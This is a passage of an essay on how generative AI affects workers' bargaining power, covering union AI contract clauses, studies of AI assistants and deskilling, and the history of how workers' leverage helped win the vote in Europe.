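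The contract text published by the Writers Guild of America (2023) lets studios use generative AI, but its most important clause removes one way of using it to cut a writer's fee. Without the clause, a studio could have a chatbot produce a poor screenplay, then pay a writer the lower rewrite rate to fix it. The clause requires the studio to pay that writer at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus an extra payment for starting without other assigned material. If a screenplay paid 100 and a rewrite 40, the clause would prevent the studio from saving 60 in fees by using an AI draft.

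| Use of AI | Terms in the writers' contracts |
|---|---|
| Studio gives a writer an AI draft | Studio must disclose it and pay as if the draft did not exist |
| Studio requires a writer to write with AI | Forbidden |
| Writer chooses to use AI | Allowed if the studio consents |
| Studio requires a plagiarism checker that uses AI | Allowed |
| Studio trains AI on scripts it owns | No ban, but writers keep the right to challenge it |
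| Studio sells an outside company the right to train AI on scripts | Since 2026, studio must notify the union and discuss payment if asked |

None of these terms guarantees that a studio will hire a writer at all. Copyright law gives studios a separate reason to hire one, since a US appeals court held in 2025 that nobody can copyright a work created entirely by AI.

The new notice rule in the Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026) applies only when an unaffiliated company pays a studio for material to train a commercial AI system that the public can use. A studio that trains a private model on its own scripts does not have to give notice under this clause. The union can ask to discuss payment for writers, but the studio does not have to agree to any.

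The union reached the 2026 deal after only about three weeks of talks. Health insurance was a more urgent problem than AI because fewer jobs and rising medical costs had strained the union's health fund. Writers Guild of America East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* says negotiators accepted a four-year term to get the money the fund needed, including a projected $280 million in new contributions from the companies. "They had us over all the barrels," the writer Marc Guggenheim told members, according to The Ankler, a trade publication. The AI terms will now run until May 2030, a long time given how quickly the technology is changing.

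If a studio breaks the contract, the union can file a grievance and then take the case to arbitration. Someone has to notice the violation first, but a writer may not be able to tell that a draft came from a chatbot if the studio hides it. The contract also requires studios to discuss their use of AI with the union at least twice a year if the union asks.

Journalists at Politico have tested a stronger clause. Their 2024 contract requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces AI tools that would significantly change their jobs or could lead to layoffs. It also requires human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. Politico launched two tools without meeting these conditions, one that published live summaries of political events and another that wrote policy reports for subscribers. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections*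 (2025) reports that an arbitrator ruled against the company on November 26, 2025, fifteen months after the union first complained. Politico later agreed to shut down the reports and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026).

Both accounts come from the union, but the outcome shows that an AI clause can constrain an employer. The arbitrator gave considerable weight to the tools' factual errors. Arguments based on errors will weaken as AI becomes more accurate, but the employer would still have to give notice and bargain over a tool that made no mistakes.

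Other unions have bargained for different protections. The actors' 2026 agreement requires producers to bargain before using a synthetic performer in a role that a human would otherwise play, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*. Parker's *Unions and the Political Economy of Automation* (2022) describes how Rotterdam dockworkers accepted automation in exchange for job guarantees until 2020. The union for Las Vegas casino staff, which had authority to call a strike in 2018, settled for retraining and advance notice. Unlike retraining, a job guarantee helps workers even when no other jobs are available.

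These contracts bind only the employers that sign them. A new studio with no union contract could pay someone a small fee to tidy up AI scripts and undercut unionised studios, much as non-union trucking firms undercut their competitors after 1980. Only about 6 per cent of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November 2026, calls for Congress to pass the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form unions and harder for employers to resist them. Workers would probably gain most from such a law if they could organise while their employers still needed them. The New York printers could offer their consent to automation in exchange for lifetime jobs, which employees cannot do once the change is complete.

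## What generative AI has done to cognitive workers so far

Some office workers had been using generative AI for more than two years when Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in May 2023. A large American software company began giving an AI assistant to its customer-support chat agents in the autumn of 2020. Researchers have since studied programmers, doctors, freelancers and others, and their results seem to conflict, partly because they measure different things. Some studies examine whether a job now needs less skill, and others test whether a person does worse without the tool. Only studies of pay and hiring come close to measuring bargaining power.

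### Spreading the best agents' know-how

In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 of a software company's chat agents. Most worked in the Philippines and helped small American businesses with problems such as payroll and taxes. A chat took about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of it finding out what was wrong. The AI assistant in the study suggested replies and relevant documents, which agents could use, edit or ignore. It used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which a supplier had trained further on recorded chats and their outcomes.

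The supplier could train only a few agents at a time, so people on the same team got the assistant in different months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15 per cent, from about 2 to 2.3. The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36 per cent. The most skilled fifth became no more productive, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

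Managers chose who got the assistant first, which could have biased the comparison, but a pilot that randomly assigned it to about half of some 50 agents gave similar results. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, also found that chat agents with an AI assistant worked faster and got better customer ratings.

Much of the gain in the American study probably came from the best agents' know-how. The assistant's supplier gave their chats extra weight in training because these agents did things that are hard to put in a manual, such as judging when to ask another question before offering a solution. After weaker agents got the assistant, their messages became more like those of the strongest agents.

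This probably made experienced agents easier to replace. Without the assistant, new agents solved about 1.8 problems an hour and took at least eight months to reach 2.5. If their output rose steadily, the employer lost a little over a month of an experienced agent's work each time it replaced one. New agents with the assistant reached 2.5 in two months, which would cut the loss to just over a week. The reduction is smaller if the assistant also makes experienced agents more productive, and agents who had it from their first day went on to solve more than 3 problems an hour.

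### Who was paid for it

The patent study's model treats the premium that experienced workers earn as a fraction of the cost of replacing them, so the premium should shrink when newcomers learn faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no individual pay records. Managers told them that bonuses for meeting targets made up 20 to 40 per cent of a typical agent's take-home pay, so agents who became faster may have earned more for a while. But companies commonly raise targets when too many people meet them, much as employers once cut piece rates when workers produced more.

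The best agents supplied the most valuable examples but gained little from the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention no payment for the use of their chats. The agents' bonuses rewarded them for solving their own customers' problems, while the company also used their answers to make other people more productive. If all 1,636 agents who got the assistant worked at once and each solved an extra 0.3 problems an hour, they would solve about 490 more an hour, as many as nearly 200 experienced agents would solve without it. Some of that gain came from OpenAI's model and the supplier's work, so the figure doesn't measure the value of the agents' contribution.

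Unlike the workers Taylor timed, chat agents could hardly keep their best methods secret, because the company already recorded every conversation. They may have more leverage when the AI assistant needs updating. The best agents copied its suggestions more often over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. If they stop working out new solutions, the next version will have fewer good examples to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may need to pay people for helping to train AI. Agents could bargain for this payment more effectively if they knew how much the company relied on their chats.

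### Whether jobs need less skill

*Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (Crowston and Bolici, 2025) sorts earlier studies of AI tools into eleven cases. It sees deskilling in six, including the call centre. In four others, experience remained as valuable as before. In the last, AI automated part of the work and the remaining work needed more skill.

The clearest example of deskilling comes from an experiment in building simple web pages. Professional programmers worked about 30 per cent faster with a language model, but almost all of the 50 non-programmers who used it finished in about the same time as the professionals. By contrast, an AI system for assigning billing codes to medical records helped experienced staff most, because they could judge its suggestions more quickly. A tool may therefore do little for beginners who can't tell whether its answers are right.

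Crowston and Bolici count a tool as deskilling if it helps novices more than experts, because people then need less skill to do the work well. That is reasonable evidence about a single task, but it may not hold for a whole job, since an employer might respond by giving everyone harder cases. An April 2026 report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked at whole jobs in more than 20 companies. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence*, it found that workers spent more time supervising automated systems, with no consistent change in the skill they needed. That fits Autor and Thompson's argument that the effect depends on which tasks are automated.

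### From producing to checking

Translators were among the first to supervise a machine's work, as agencies began sending them machine translations to correct. Agencies pay less for this than for translating from scratch. If the rate per word is 40 per cent lower, a translator has to work two thirds faster to earn the same per hour. That can be impossible when the machine translation reads well but has the wrong meaning, because the translator has to compare every sentence with the original.

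*From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) argues that freelance writers and programmers now face the same change. Freelancers told Rajpal in interviews that clients use AI for routine work, then hire someone to fix the result for less than they used to pay for original work. The study is unfinished and gives no figures for how common this practice is or how much pay has fallen.

The evidence that freelancers have lost work is better. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that in the eight months after ChatGPT's release, job posts for writing and coding on a freelance platform fell by 21 per cent relative to posts for less exposed work. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that freelancers in exposed occupations got about 2 per cent fewer contracts and earned about 5 per cent less. The larger fall in earnings could mean lower rates or smaller jobs. Freelancers with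 the best ratings did no better than the rest.

If a mistake would be expensive and few people could spot it, a client may need the person who checks AI's work as much as it once needed the author. But Rajpal thinks clients underestimate how hard checking is and assume almost anyone can do it. Freelancers who only correct drafts also get less practice at writing their own, so over time they have less to offer a client who wants original work.

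Salaried programmers are moving in the same direction. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that AI generates about three quarters of the company's new code, up from about half in late 2025. Engineers approve the code before Google uses it.

### What AI agents can do unaided

The call-centre assistant could only suggest what to say next. By late 2026, AI agents, which carry out long series of steps on their own, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still fail at some tasks, so someone has to check their work.

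A higher success rate for AI agents can quickly reduce how much human work a company needs. Suppose a programmer takes three hours to do a task and half an hour to check an AI agent's attempt at it. If the attempt is no good, the programmer has to do the whole task from scratch.

| AI agent's success rate | Programmer's average time per task (hours) | Share of that time spent checking |
|---|---|---|
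| No AI agent | 3.0 | – |
| 20% | 2.9 | 17% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 25% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 63% |

Giving the task to an AI agent first would hardly be worthwhile if the agent succeeded 20 per cent of the time. If it succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the company could do the same work with about a quarter as many programmers, but would rely heavily on them to recognise bad results. Rajpal expects AI to take over the checking too, which would end that reliance.

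In the bargaining formula, a more reliable AI agent raises both output and the employer's fallback, so the programmers' pay could go either way.

### Learning to program with AI

People may never learn to check AI's work if it does the tasks they would have learned from. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a set of tools for writing programs that do several things at once. They gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant that could write the complete answer. All the programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs and could search the web, and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

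The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellows programme supported the research, gives averages of 50 and 67 per cent, a slightly larger gap. The difference was greatest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a checker most needs. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

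Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they had to solve the problems they ran into. The typical participant without AI encountered three errors, compared with one for the typical participant with it. Within the AI group, scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant.

| How participants used the assistant | Participants | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score (%) |
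|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65 |
| Let the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Began with questions, then let the assistant take over | 4 | 22 | 35 |
| Repeatedly asked the assistant to find or check errors | 4 | 31 | 24 |

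The groups in the table are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so people who asked for explanations may have been more interested in Trio to begin with. The experiment as a whole was randomised, but it lasted about an hour and nobody needed Trio for their job. It measured how well people learned something new, not whether they lost a skill they already had. The assistant was a chatbot that responded only when asked, and Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents, which leave people even less to do, to harm learning more.

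Call-centre agents, however, seem to have learned from AI. When their assistant stopped working for a few minutes or hours, people who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. These estimates are imprecise because outages were rare. The improvement appeared among people who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, whereas the programmers who relied most on AI learned least. This may be because someone who sends a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts, while a programmer who pastes in working code may learn only that it works.

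### Doctors working without AI

Experienced workers might also lose skills they already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics who use a camera to look for precancerous growths in the colon. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. This AI isn't generative, but it raises the same question about skill. The clinics turned it on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

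In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI (145 of 648). The fall remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced growths the doctors found per examination did not change.

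Other changes at the clinics could explain the fall. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. They averaged about 27 years' experience, and Osmani doubts that they could lose a skill in three months. They may just have changed their habits.

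*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill after using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a longer study from Norway, which followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 examinations before, during and after a period of using similar software. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

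| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly worse after using it than before, but the study was too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the more experienced doctors, a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent is within the margin of error, and that would be almost as large as the fall in Poland. The two studies leave it uncertain whether this kind of AI makes doctors less skilled.

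Even if the Polish doctors did lose skill, nobody measured whether they lost bargaining power, and the same is true of the programmers. The doctors' clinics still needed a doctor for every examination, because the software only marked spots on a screen. Their fallback, a job at another hospital, would have worsened only if that hospital lacked the software and cared how well doctors worked without it.

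### Whose skills a firm maintains

Employers have their own reason to keep people in practice, since someone has to do the work when AI fails. Singh and colleagues model a firm deciding how much work to give a person when AI usually does it better. Giving the person more work lowers output today but provides a more skilled backup later.

A simplified example shows the trade-off. Suppose AI can do 90 tasks a day and a worker can do 50. If the firm gives the worker a fifth of the work, it loses 8 tasks on each day that AI functions. That practice would raise the worker's capacity to 60 tasks a day by next year, while without it the worker would get rusty and manage only 40. The firm would then get 20 more tasks done on each day that AI fails. If AI fails on a fraction *p* of days in both years, practice pays for itself when

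20p > 8(1 − p)

which means that AI has to fail more than 29 per cent of the time. With a failure rate of 5 per cent, the firm would give up 7.6 tasks a day on average to gain 1. An employer might still pay for practice if it couldn't afford to fail at all, as in air traffic control.

If workers can't leave, the firm in the model gives the most practice to the least skilled, because they have the most room to improve. Workers who can move prefer jobs that build valuable skills. The model assumes that standard pay scales keep firms from offering more money, so firms compete for these workers by offering practice. Firms have the most reason to offer it to people who are almost as good as the AI, because extra skill is worth more to those people and the firm loses less output by letting them do the work. The firm may therefore shift practice from its least skilled workers to its most skilled.

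In this model, being able to leave a job can protect a person's skills as well as their pay. But the benefit may go to people who already have good alternatives, while beginners get less practice. That would be a serious problem in occupations that rely on beginners becoming experts.

Better AI has mixed effects in the model. The firm needs a backup less if the AI fails less often, but firms may offer mobile workers more practice if the AI does better work when it functions, because those workers then have more to learn.

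Singh and colleagues did not test the model on real firms, but they note that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI. The requirement costs Shell little and suggests that at least one large employer is worried about losing skills, but it doesn't show which workers firms will choose to train.

### Jobs for young workers

The strongest evidence that AI has hurt early-career workers comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University analysed data from ADP, the country's largest payroll company. In the November 2025 version, they estimate that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew. Pay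 changed much less than employment.

The Stanford economists controlled for firm-wide changes, so a company that cut every kind of job equally would not produce this result. They also found that the losses were mainly in work where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it. Rising interest rates and technology companies' overhiring during the pandemic may still explain part of the fall, but they are less likely to explain all of it, because the pattern remained when the economists left out technology companies.

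Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found much smaller effects in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. In the May 2025 version of their paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they report that AI users saved about 3 per cent of their working time, but they found no effect on earnings or recorded hours. Their estimates rule out average changes larger than 1 per cent. The European Central Bank's 2026 survey evidence also shows no sign of general job losses, and firms that used AI heavily were more likely to take on staff. However, growing firms may be more likely both to hire and to buy AI.

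The American and Danish results can both be right. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 6 per cent of an occupation, a 16 per cent fall in their number lowers total employment by only about 1 per cent. The Danish averages mostly reflect people who already had jobs, while the American fall could come largely from firms hiring fewer beginners. The Danish surveys also ended in 2024, when AI could do much less without help than it can now.

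A fall in hiring should weaken young workers' fallback. In the base case, a fallback of 40 represented a 62 per cent chance of finding another job that pays 65. If that chance falls by 16 per cent, to about 52 per cent, the fallback drops to 34 and the wage drops from 65 to 62. Such a small change in pay could be hard to detect, especially if firms set starting pay by a fixed scale. The steady pay in the Stanford data is compatible with some loss of bargaining power, though it isn't evidence of one.

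### Bargaining power itself

None of these studies observes an employer and a worker negotiating. The call-centre study tests whether AI helps newcomers become proficient sooner, which is one part of replaceability, and the payroll study tests whether there are fewer jobs for young people, one part of their fallback. Neither can test Lane's suggestion that the mere possibility of replacement holds down pay. No one has measured whether AI has reduced workers' share of the surplus or whether it could keep an office running through a strike.

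Resignations are hard to interpret as a measure of workers' ability to refuse bad terms. In the call centre, agents with less than six months' experience were about 40 per cent less likely to leave if they had the assistant. Customers were also politer to agents who had it, so the newer agents may have stayed because they liked the job more. If the same thing happened today, the reason could instead be that other call centres had stopped hiring.

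Freelance platforms might offer a better test because clients and freelancers agree on a price for each job, and AI services sometimes have outages. If clients' ability to use AI holds down pay, freelancers should get better offers for urgent writing or coding during a long outage than on an ordinary day. Pay for work that AI can't do should stay the same.

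## How workers' leverage has brought political influence

Workers can strike to press a government for the vote, as well as to press an employer for higher pay. If they win the vote, they get a say in taxes, schools and the law on strikes itself. In much of nineteenth-century Europe, workers could stop a mine or a railway long before they could vote. Historians disagree about how far this power to strike helped them win the vote, because wars, party rivalry and new ideas also contributed.

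### Why an elite would share the vote

The rich governed most of Europe in 1830 and could expect poorer voters to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the rich shared the vote anyway because they feared revolution. Public spending alone might not have calmed the poor, who had reason to expect it to stop once the unrest passed. The vote is harder to take back, so extending it made the promise of future redistribution believable.

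Suppose an excluded worker lives on 40 a year, and the elite could raise that to at most 60 through transfers. A revolution would destroy some wealth and leave the worker with 50 a year. If the poor can threaten revolution only one year in five, and the elite pays only in those years, the worker can expect an average of 44. Revolution is the better choice, so the elite has to offer the vote, which brings the worker 60 every year. If the poor can threaten revolution four years in five, the average is 56, and the elite can keep power by paying.

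Acemoglu and Robinson argue that workers who are always well organised are less likely to get the vote. They think this helps explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, became a full democracy only in 1919. Bismarck's government introduced social insurance in the 1880s, but parliament could not appoint ministers. Workers' leverage can bring benefits without political power, so people whose leverage may soon fade have the most reason to insist on a lasting right.

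British politicians talked about the danger of revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the electoral reform of 1832, told parliament he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". But he had reason to stress the danger, because he was trying to win over opponents of reform. The next large reform, in 1867, followed an economic slump and riots in Hyde Park, and raised the number of voters from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. The share of ten-year-olds in school then rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900. Taxes rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927, though the First World War accounts for part of that increase.

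### The Belgian strike of 1893

In 1892 only men who paid enough tax could vote for Belgium's parliament, and they made up scarcely 2 per cent of the population, according to Canon van Vlaanderen's *Fighting for the Vote*. The Belgian Workers' Party wanted one vote for every man, but parliament refused on April 11, 1893.

The party's leaders were slower to act than its members. Many members thought Jean Volders was too conciliatory, and he endorsed a general strike on April 12 after they challenged him, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. Coal miners from the Borinage district had pressed hardest for the strike, according to WordDisk's *1893 Belgian General Strike*, which estimates that about 200,000 people took part. A telegram from Brussels, printed as Press Association's *Labour Riots*, put the number at 50,000 on April 18. The lower figure may count only people on strike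 that day.

Work stopped in the industrial town of Charleroi, and a strike by Brussels compositors kept newspapers from appearing. The Spectator's *News of the Week* reported that rioting spread and a crowd nearly killed the mayor of Brussels. Soldiers, police and the civic guard fought the strikers, 13 to 20 of whom died.

On April 18 the lower house voted 119 to 14 for a compromise proposed by a member named Nyssens. Every man over 25 got a vote, but older heads of household and property owners could get a second, and educated men could get a third. Voting also became compulsory. The party accepted this as a first step and called off the strike. The table shows how the new rules worked in the 1894 election.

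| Votes per man | Number of men | Share of electorate | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 854,000 | 62% | 40% |
| Two | 294,000 | 21% | 28% |
| Three | 223,000 | 16% | 32% |

The electorate grew about ninefold, and the Workers' Party won 28 of the 152 seats in the lower house. But some men had more than one vote, so those with only one, most of them workers or small farmers, held a minority of the votes even though they were a majority of voters.

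Parliament had rejected every plan for reform a week before it accepted this one, so the strike almost certainly forced the change. Members may have feared the riots more than the lost production, since a week without coal does limited damage. The party struck for equal votes in 1902, with more people, and got nothing. About 400,000 workers struck in 1913 and got a promise that a commission would study the issue. Belgian men got equal votes in 1919, after the First World War.

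### Revolutions in other countries

One successful strike can't establish a general pattern. The threat of revolution is also hard to measure, because a government that takes it seriously may prevent the revolution. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) therefore measured the threat by revolutions in neighbouring countries. News of these revolutions could frighten a government and encourage its opponents even when nothing had changed at home. In March 1848, for example, the Danish king promised a wider franchise as revolutions spread across central Europe.

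Aidt and Jensen tracked the share of men who could vote in 12 Western European countries between 1820 and 1938, and the dates of reforms in a wider sample of 21 countries. One extra revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of almost 2 percentage points in that share, and about 30 points in the long run. The long-run figure is sensitive to how much of each gain carries over to the next year. It implies about 94 per cent, and if the true amount were 90 per cent, the long-run rise would be less than 20 points. An extra revolution also raised the odds of a reform by 75 per cent, which would turn a 5 per cent chance in a given year into about 8 per cent.

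Aidt and Jensen tested whether liberal ideas might have caused both the revolutions and the reforms. They counted the influential liberal and radical writers from each country, at home and in exile, and found that controlling for them did not reduce the estimated effect of the revolutions on reform. The order of events is also consistent with this effect, since nearly all the reforms in 1820, 1830 and 1848 came after the revolutions.

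The economist Roger Congleton objects that countries adopted almost all these reforms through their existing constitutional rules, that no country had a large revolt before every reform, and that many large demonstrations achieved nothing. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* quotes this objection and replies that the threat of revolt matters rather than revolt itself. This reply is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute with any single case. Aidt and Jensen's results are better evidence because they could have contradicted the theory. However, they concern fear of revolution, and many nineteenth-century revolutionaries were lawyers, students and artisans who could not have shut down a factory.

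### Whose protests lead to democracy

Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019), in *Who Revolts?*, come closer to testing workers' leverage. They recorded which social group dominated each mass movement against a government in about 150 countries from 1900 to 2006. Democracy followed most often when industrial workers dominated the movement. This result held up well when they allowed for other explanations, while the results for the urban middle classes were mixed. Movements dominated by peasants rarely brought democratic reform.

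Workplace power may be one reason why workers' movements lead to democracy more often than peasants' movements. Dahl, Gjerløw and Rudolfsen point out in *The Pillars of Protest* that industrial workers can halt parts of the economy that a government relies on, whereas many peasants grow food mainly for themselves and produce little that the government needs. But the two kinds of movement also differ in their methods and aims. Of the movements dominated by industrial workers, 69 per cent relied mainly on nonviolent methods, compared with 25 per cent of those led by peasants. Since 1946, 44 per cent of campaigns that included workers have had an ideology of democracy and human rights, compared with 30 per cent of those that included peasants. The difference in outcomes may therefore be partly due to more workers' movements having democracy as a goal.

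Organisation may be another reason for workers' political influence. In *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*, Dahlum and colleagues contrast Tunisia, where organised labour joined a broad coalition in the Arab Spring, with Egypt, where the democracy movement drew mainly on middle-class professionals. Tunisia was then a democracy for about a decade, while in Egypt the army took power in 2013.

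The power of protest also seems to depend on the period. *Only a Moment in Time?* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026) studied campaigns for democracy with at least 1,000 participants between 1900 and 2019. These campaigns made a transition to democracy more likely from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, but had no detectable effect before or after. The peak is unlikely to be due to chance, because it would noticeably flatten only if more than 20 of the successful campaigns had failed. The later decline is less certain, since about ten more successes would have removed much of it.

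This can be consistent with the European evidence, because a government that widens the vote at the first sign of danger may never face a campaign, and a partial reform like Belgium's may not count as a transition to democracy. But it suggests that mass protest needs favourable conditions. In 1989 the Soviet Union would no longer send troops to protect Eastern European governments from protesters, and this had little to do with the protesters' place in the economy.

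### War, party rivalry and people who could not strike

Governments fighting a mass war need soldiers, and it is awkward to conscript men who are not allowed to vote. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30, which almost tripled the electorate. Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that war led to reform. War gives people leverage because the state needs them as soldiers as well as workers. This can't explain every reform, since Sweden stayed out of the First World War and still agreed to full democracy in 1918, when its conservatives faced large workers' protests and could see revolutions in Russia and Germany.

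Politicians may also widen the vote to beat their rivals. In 1867 Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives, with 290 seats to their opponents' 360, passed a more generous reform than the Liberal one they had just defeated. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that he was looking for votes, because the reform enlarged the electorate by 145 per cent in the towns, where Conservatives were weak, and by only 45 per cent in the counties. The Conservatives lost the next election, but Disraeli may simply have misjudged the new voters. Party rivalry explains the details of the reform well, but public pressure better explains why both parties expected some reform.

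Other groups won the vote despite having little power to stop production. In September 1893, five months after the Belgian strike, New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections. Campaigners had collected nearly 32,000 signatures that year. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values explain women's suffrage better than fear of revolution does. They argue that women's suffrage did little to redistribute money from rich to poor, so the men in power had less to lose. If they are right, leverage matters most when a concession would cost those in power a lot of money.

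Intellectuals had even less industrial power than women, many of whom worked in factories. Yet *Intellectuals and Democratization, 1905–1912 and 1989–1996* (Kurzman and Leahey, 2004) credits intellectuals with an important part in the new democracies of the decade before the First World War. It also found that between 1989 and 1996, countries where more adults had higher education tended to make larger gains in democracy. Education could have contributed in ways that didn't depend on intellectuals, for instance by making many people less willing to obey a dictator.

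### Coal and oil

In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argued that coal helped workers win democratic rights between the 1880s and the 1940s because industrial countries depended on it and a few groups of workers could cut off the supply. Miners worked underground, out of their managers' sight, and the coal travelled along a few fixed routes by rail and through docks. A strike by miners, railwaymen and dockers could therefore stop factories across a country.

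Producing oil took fewer workers than mining coal, and they worked above ground under supervision. Pumps and pipelines moved it without trains, and a tanker could sail to another port if dockers went on strike. Mitchell argued that American officials used Marshall Plan money to move Western Europe from coal to oil, partly to weaken the miners. Europe was also short of coal after the war, which is a simpler reason to import oil.

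British strikes give his argument some support. Miners' strikes in 1972 and early 1974 caused power cuts and a three-day working week, and the second led to an election that the government lost. When miners struck again in 1984, the government had built up coal stocks and power stations burned far more oil. The miners returned to work after a year, having won nothing. But miners had also lost in 1926, when coal had no serious rival, because the government had prepared for the strike and the other unions ended their supporting strike after nine days.

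Historians have also found large coal industries in countries that were not democracies. Victor Seow's *Carbon Technocracy* (2021) describes Fushun in Manchuria, once East Asia's largest coal mine, where Japanese and then Chinese governments used coal to strengthen the state. Germany and Russia mined huge amounts of coal before 1914 without becoming democracies. In New Zealand and Denmark, small farmers contributed more to democratic reform than miners did.

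Oil workers have sometimes had enormous leverage. American refinery workers lost much of theirs because of automatic controls, not because they worked with oil. In late 1978, Iranian oil workers cut production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, which helped bring down the Shah. The strikers had little control over what followed, an Islamic republic in which clerics held the highest power.

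Mitchell's account is persuasive about why miners' strikes frightened governments, but weaker as a general history of democracy. Control of energy seems to have helped workers where they already had unions and parties that could turn a strike into a political demand.

### Governments that live on oil

Oil may also weaken people's influence by paying for the government. A state that sells oil needs fewer taxpayers, and a small workforce, often partly foreign, can produce the oil. If governments share power because they need people's work and taxes, these states should be less democratic.

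In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He estimated that a country as dependent on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower on a ten-point scale of democracy than it otherwise would have. He argued that this was partly because such governments can tax lightly, spend generously and pay for large security forces. During the Arab Spring in 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and pay. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, an oil state can afford to keep paying its citizens without offering them the vote.

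Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that many oil states might have been dictatorships even without oil. The Gulf monarchies, for instance, were not democracies before anyone found oil there. Using records for up to 168 countries going back to 1800, Haber and Menaldo compared each country with itself as its resource income changed. They found no general tendency for that income to make countries less democratic, and some signs that it made them more so.

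Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 by analysing the same data. They pointed out that foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when many governments nationalised the industry and began to collect the money themselves. Andersen and Ross found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely since about 1980, but not before.

The reply is convincing on the main point, because oil can't free a government from depending on its taxpayers if a foreign company keeps the profits. But Haber and Menaldo's objection limits what the evidence can show. Oil seems to do more to help dictatorships survive than to destroy democracies.

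That distinction explains why Norway's democracy survived oil wealth. All Norwegian men could vote by 1898 and all women by 1913, but the country didn't find its first large oil field until 1969. Norwegian industry ran mostly on hydroelectric power, which kept it scattered around the country, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Norwegians overthrow capitalist rule, 1931-35*. Workers were nevertheless well organised long before the oil was found. They fought a huge lockout in 1931, and the Labour Party took office in 1935. When the oil money came, voters, unions, courts and opposition parties could already argue over how to spend it. The government put much of it into a public fund and still pays for most of its spending with other revenue, mainly taxes. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can survive oil wealth, but not that it could survive if it no longer needed its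 people's work.

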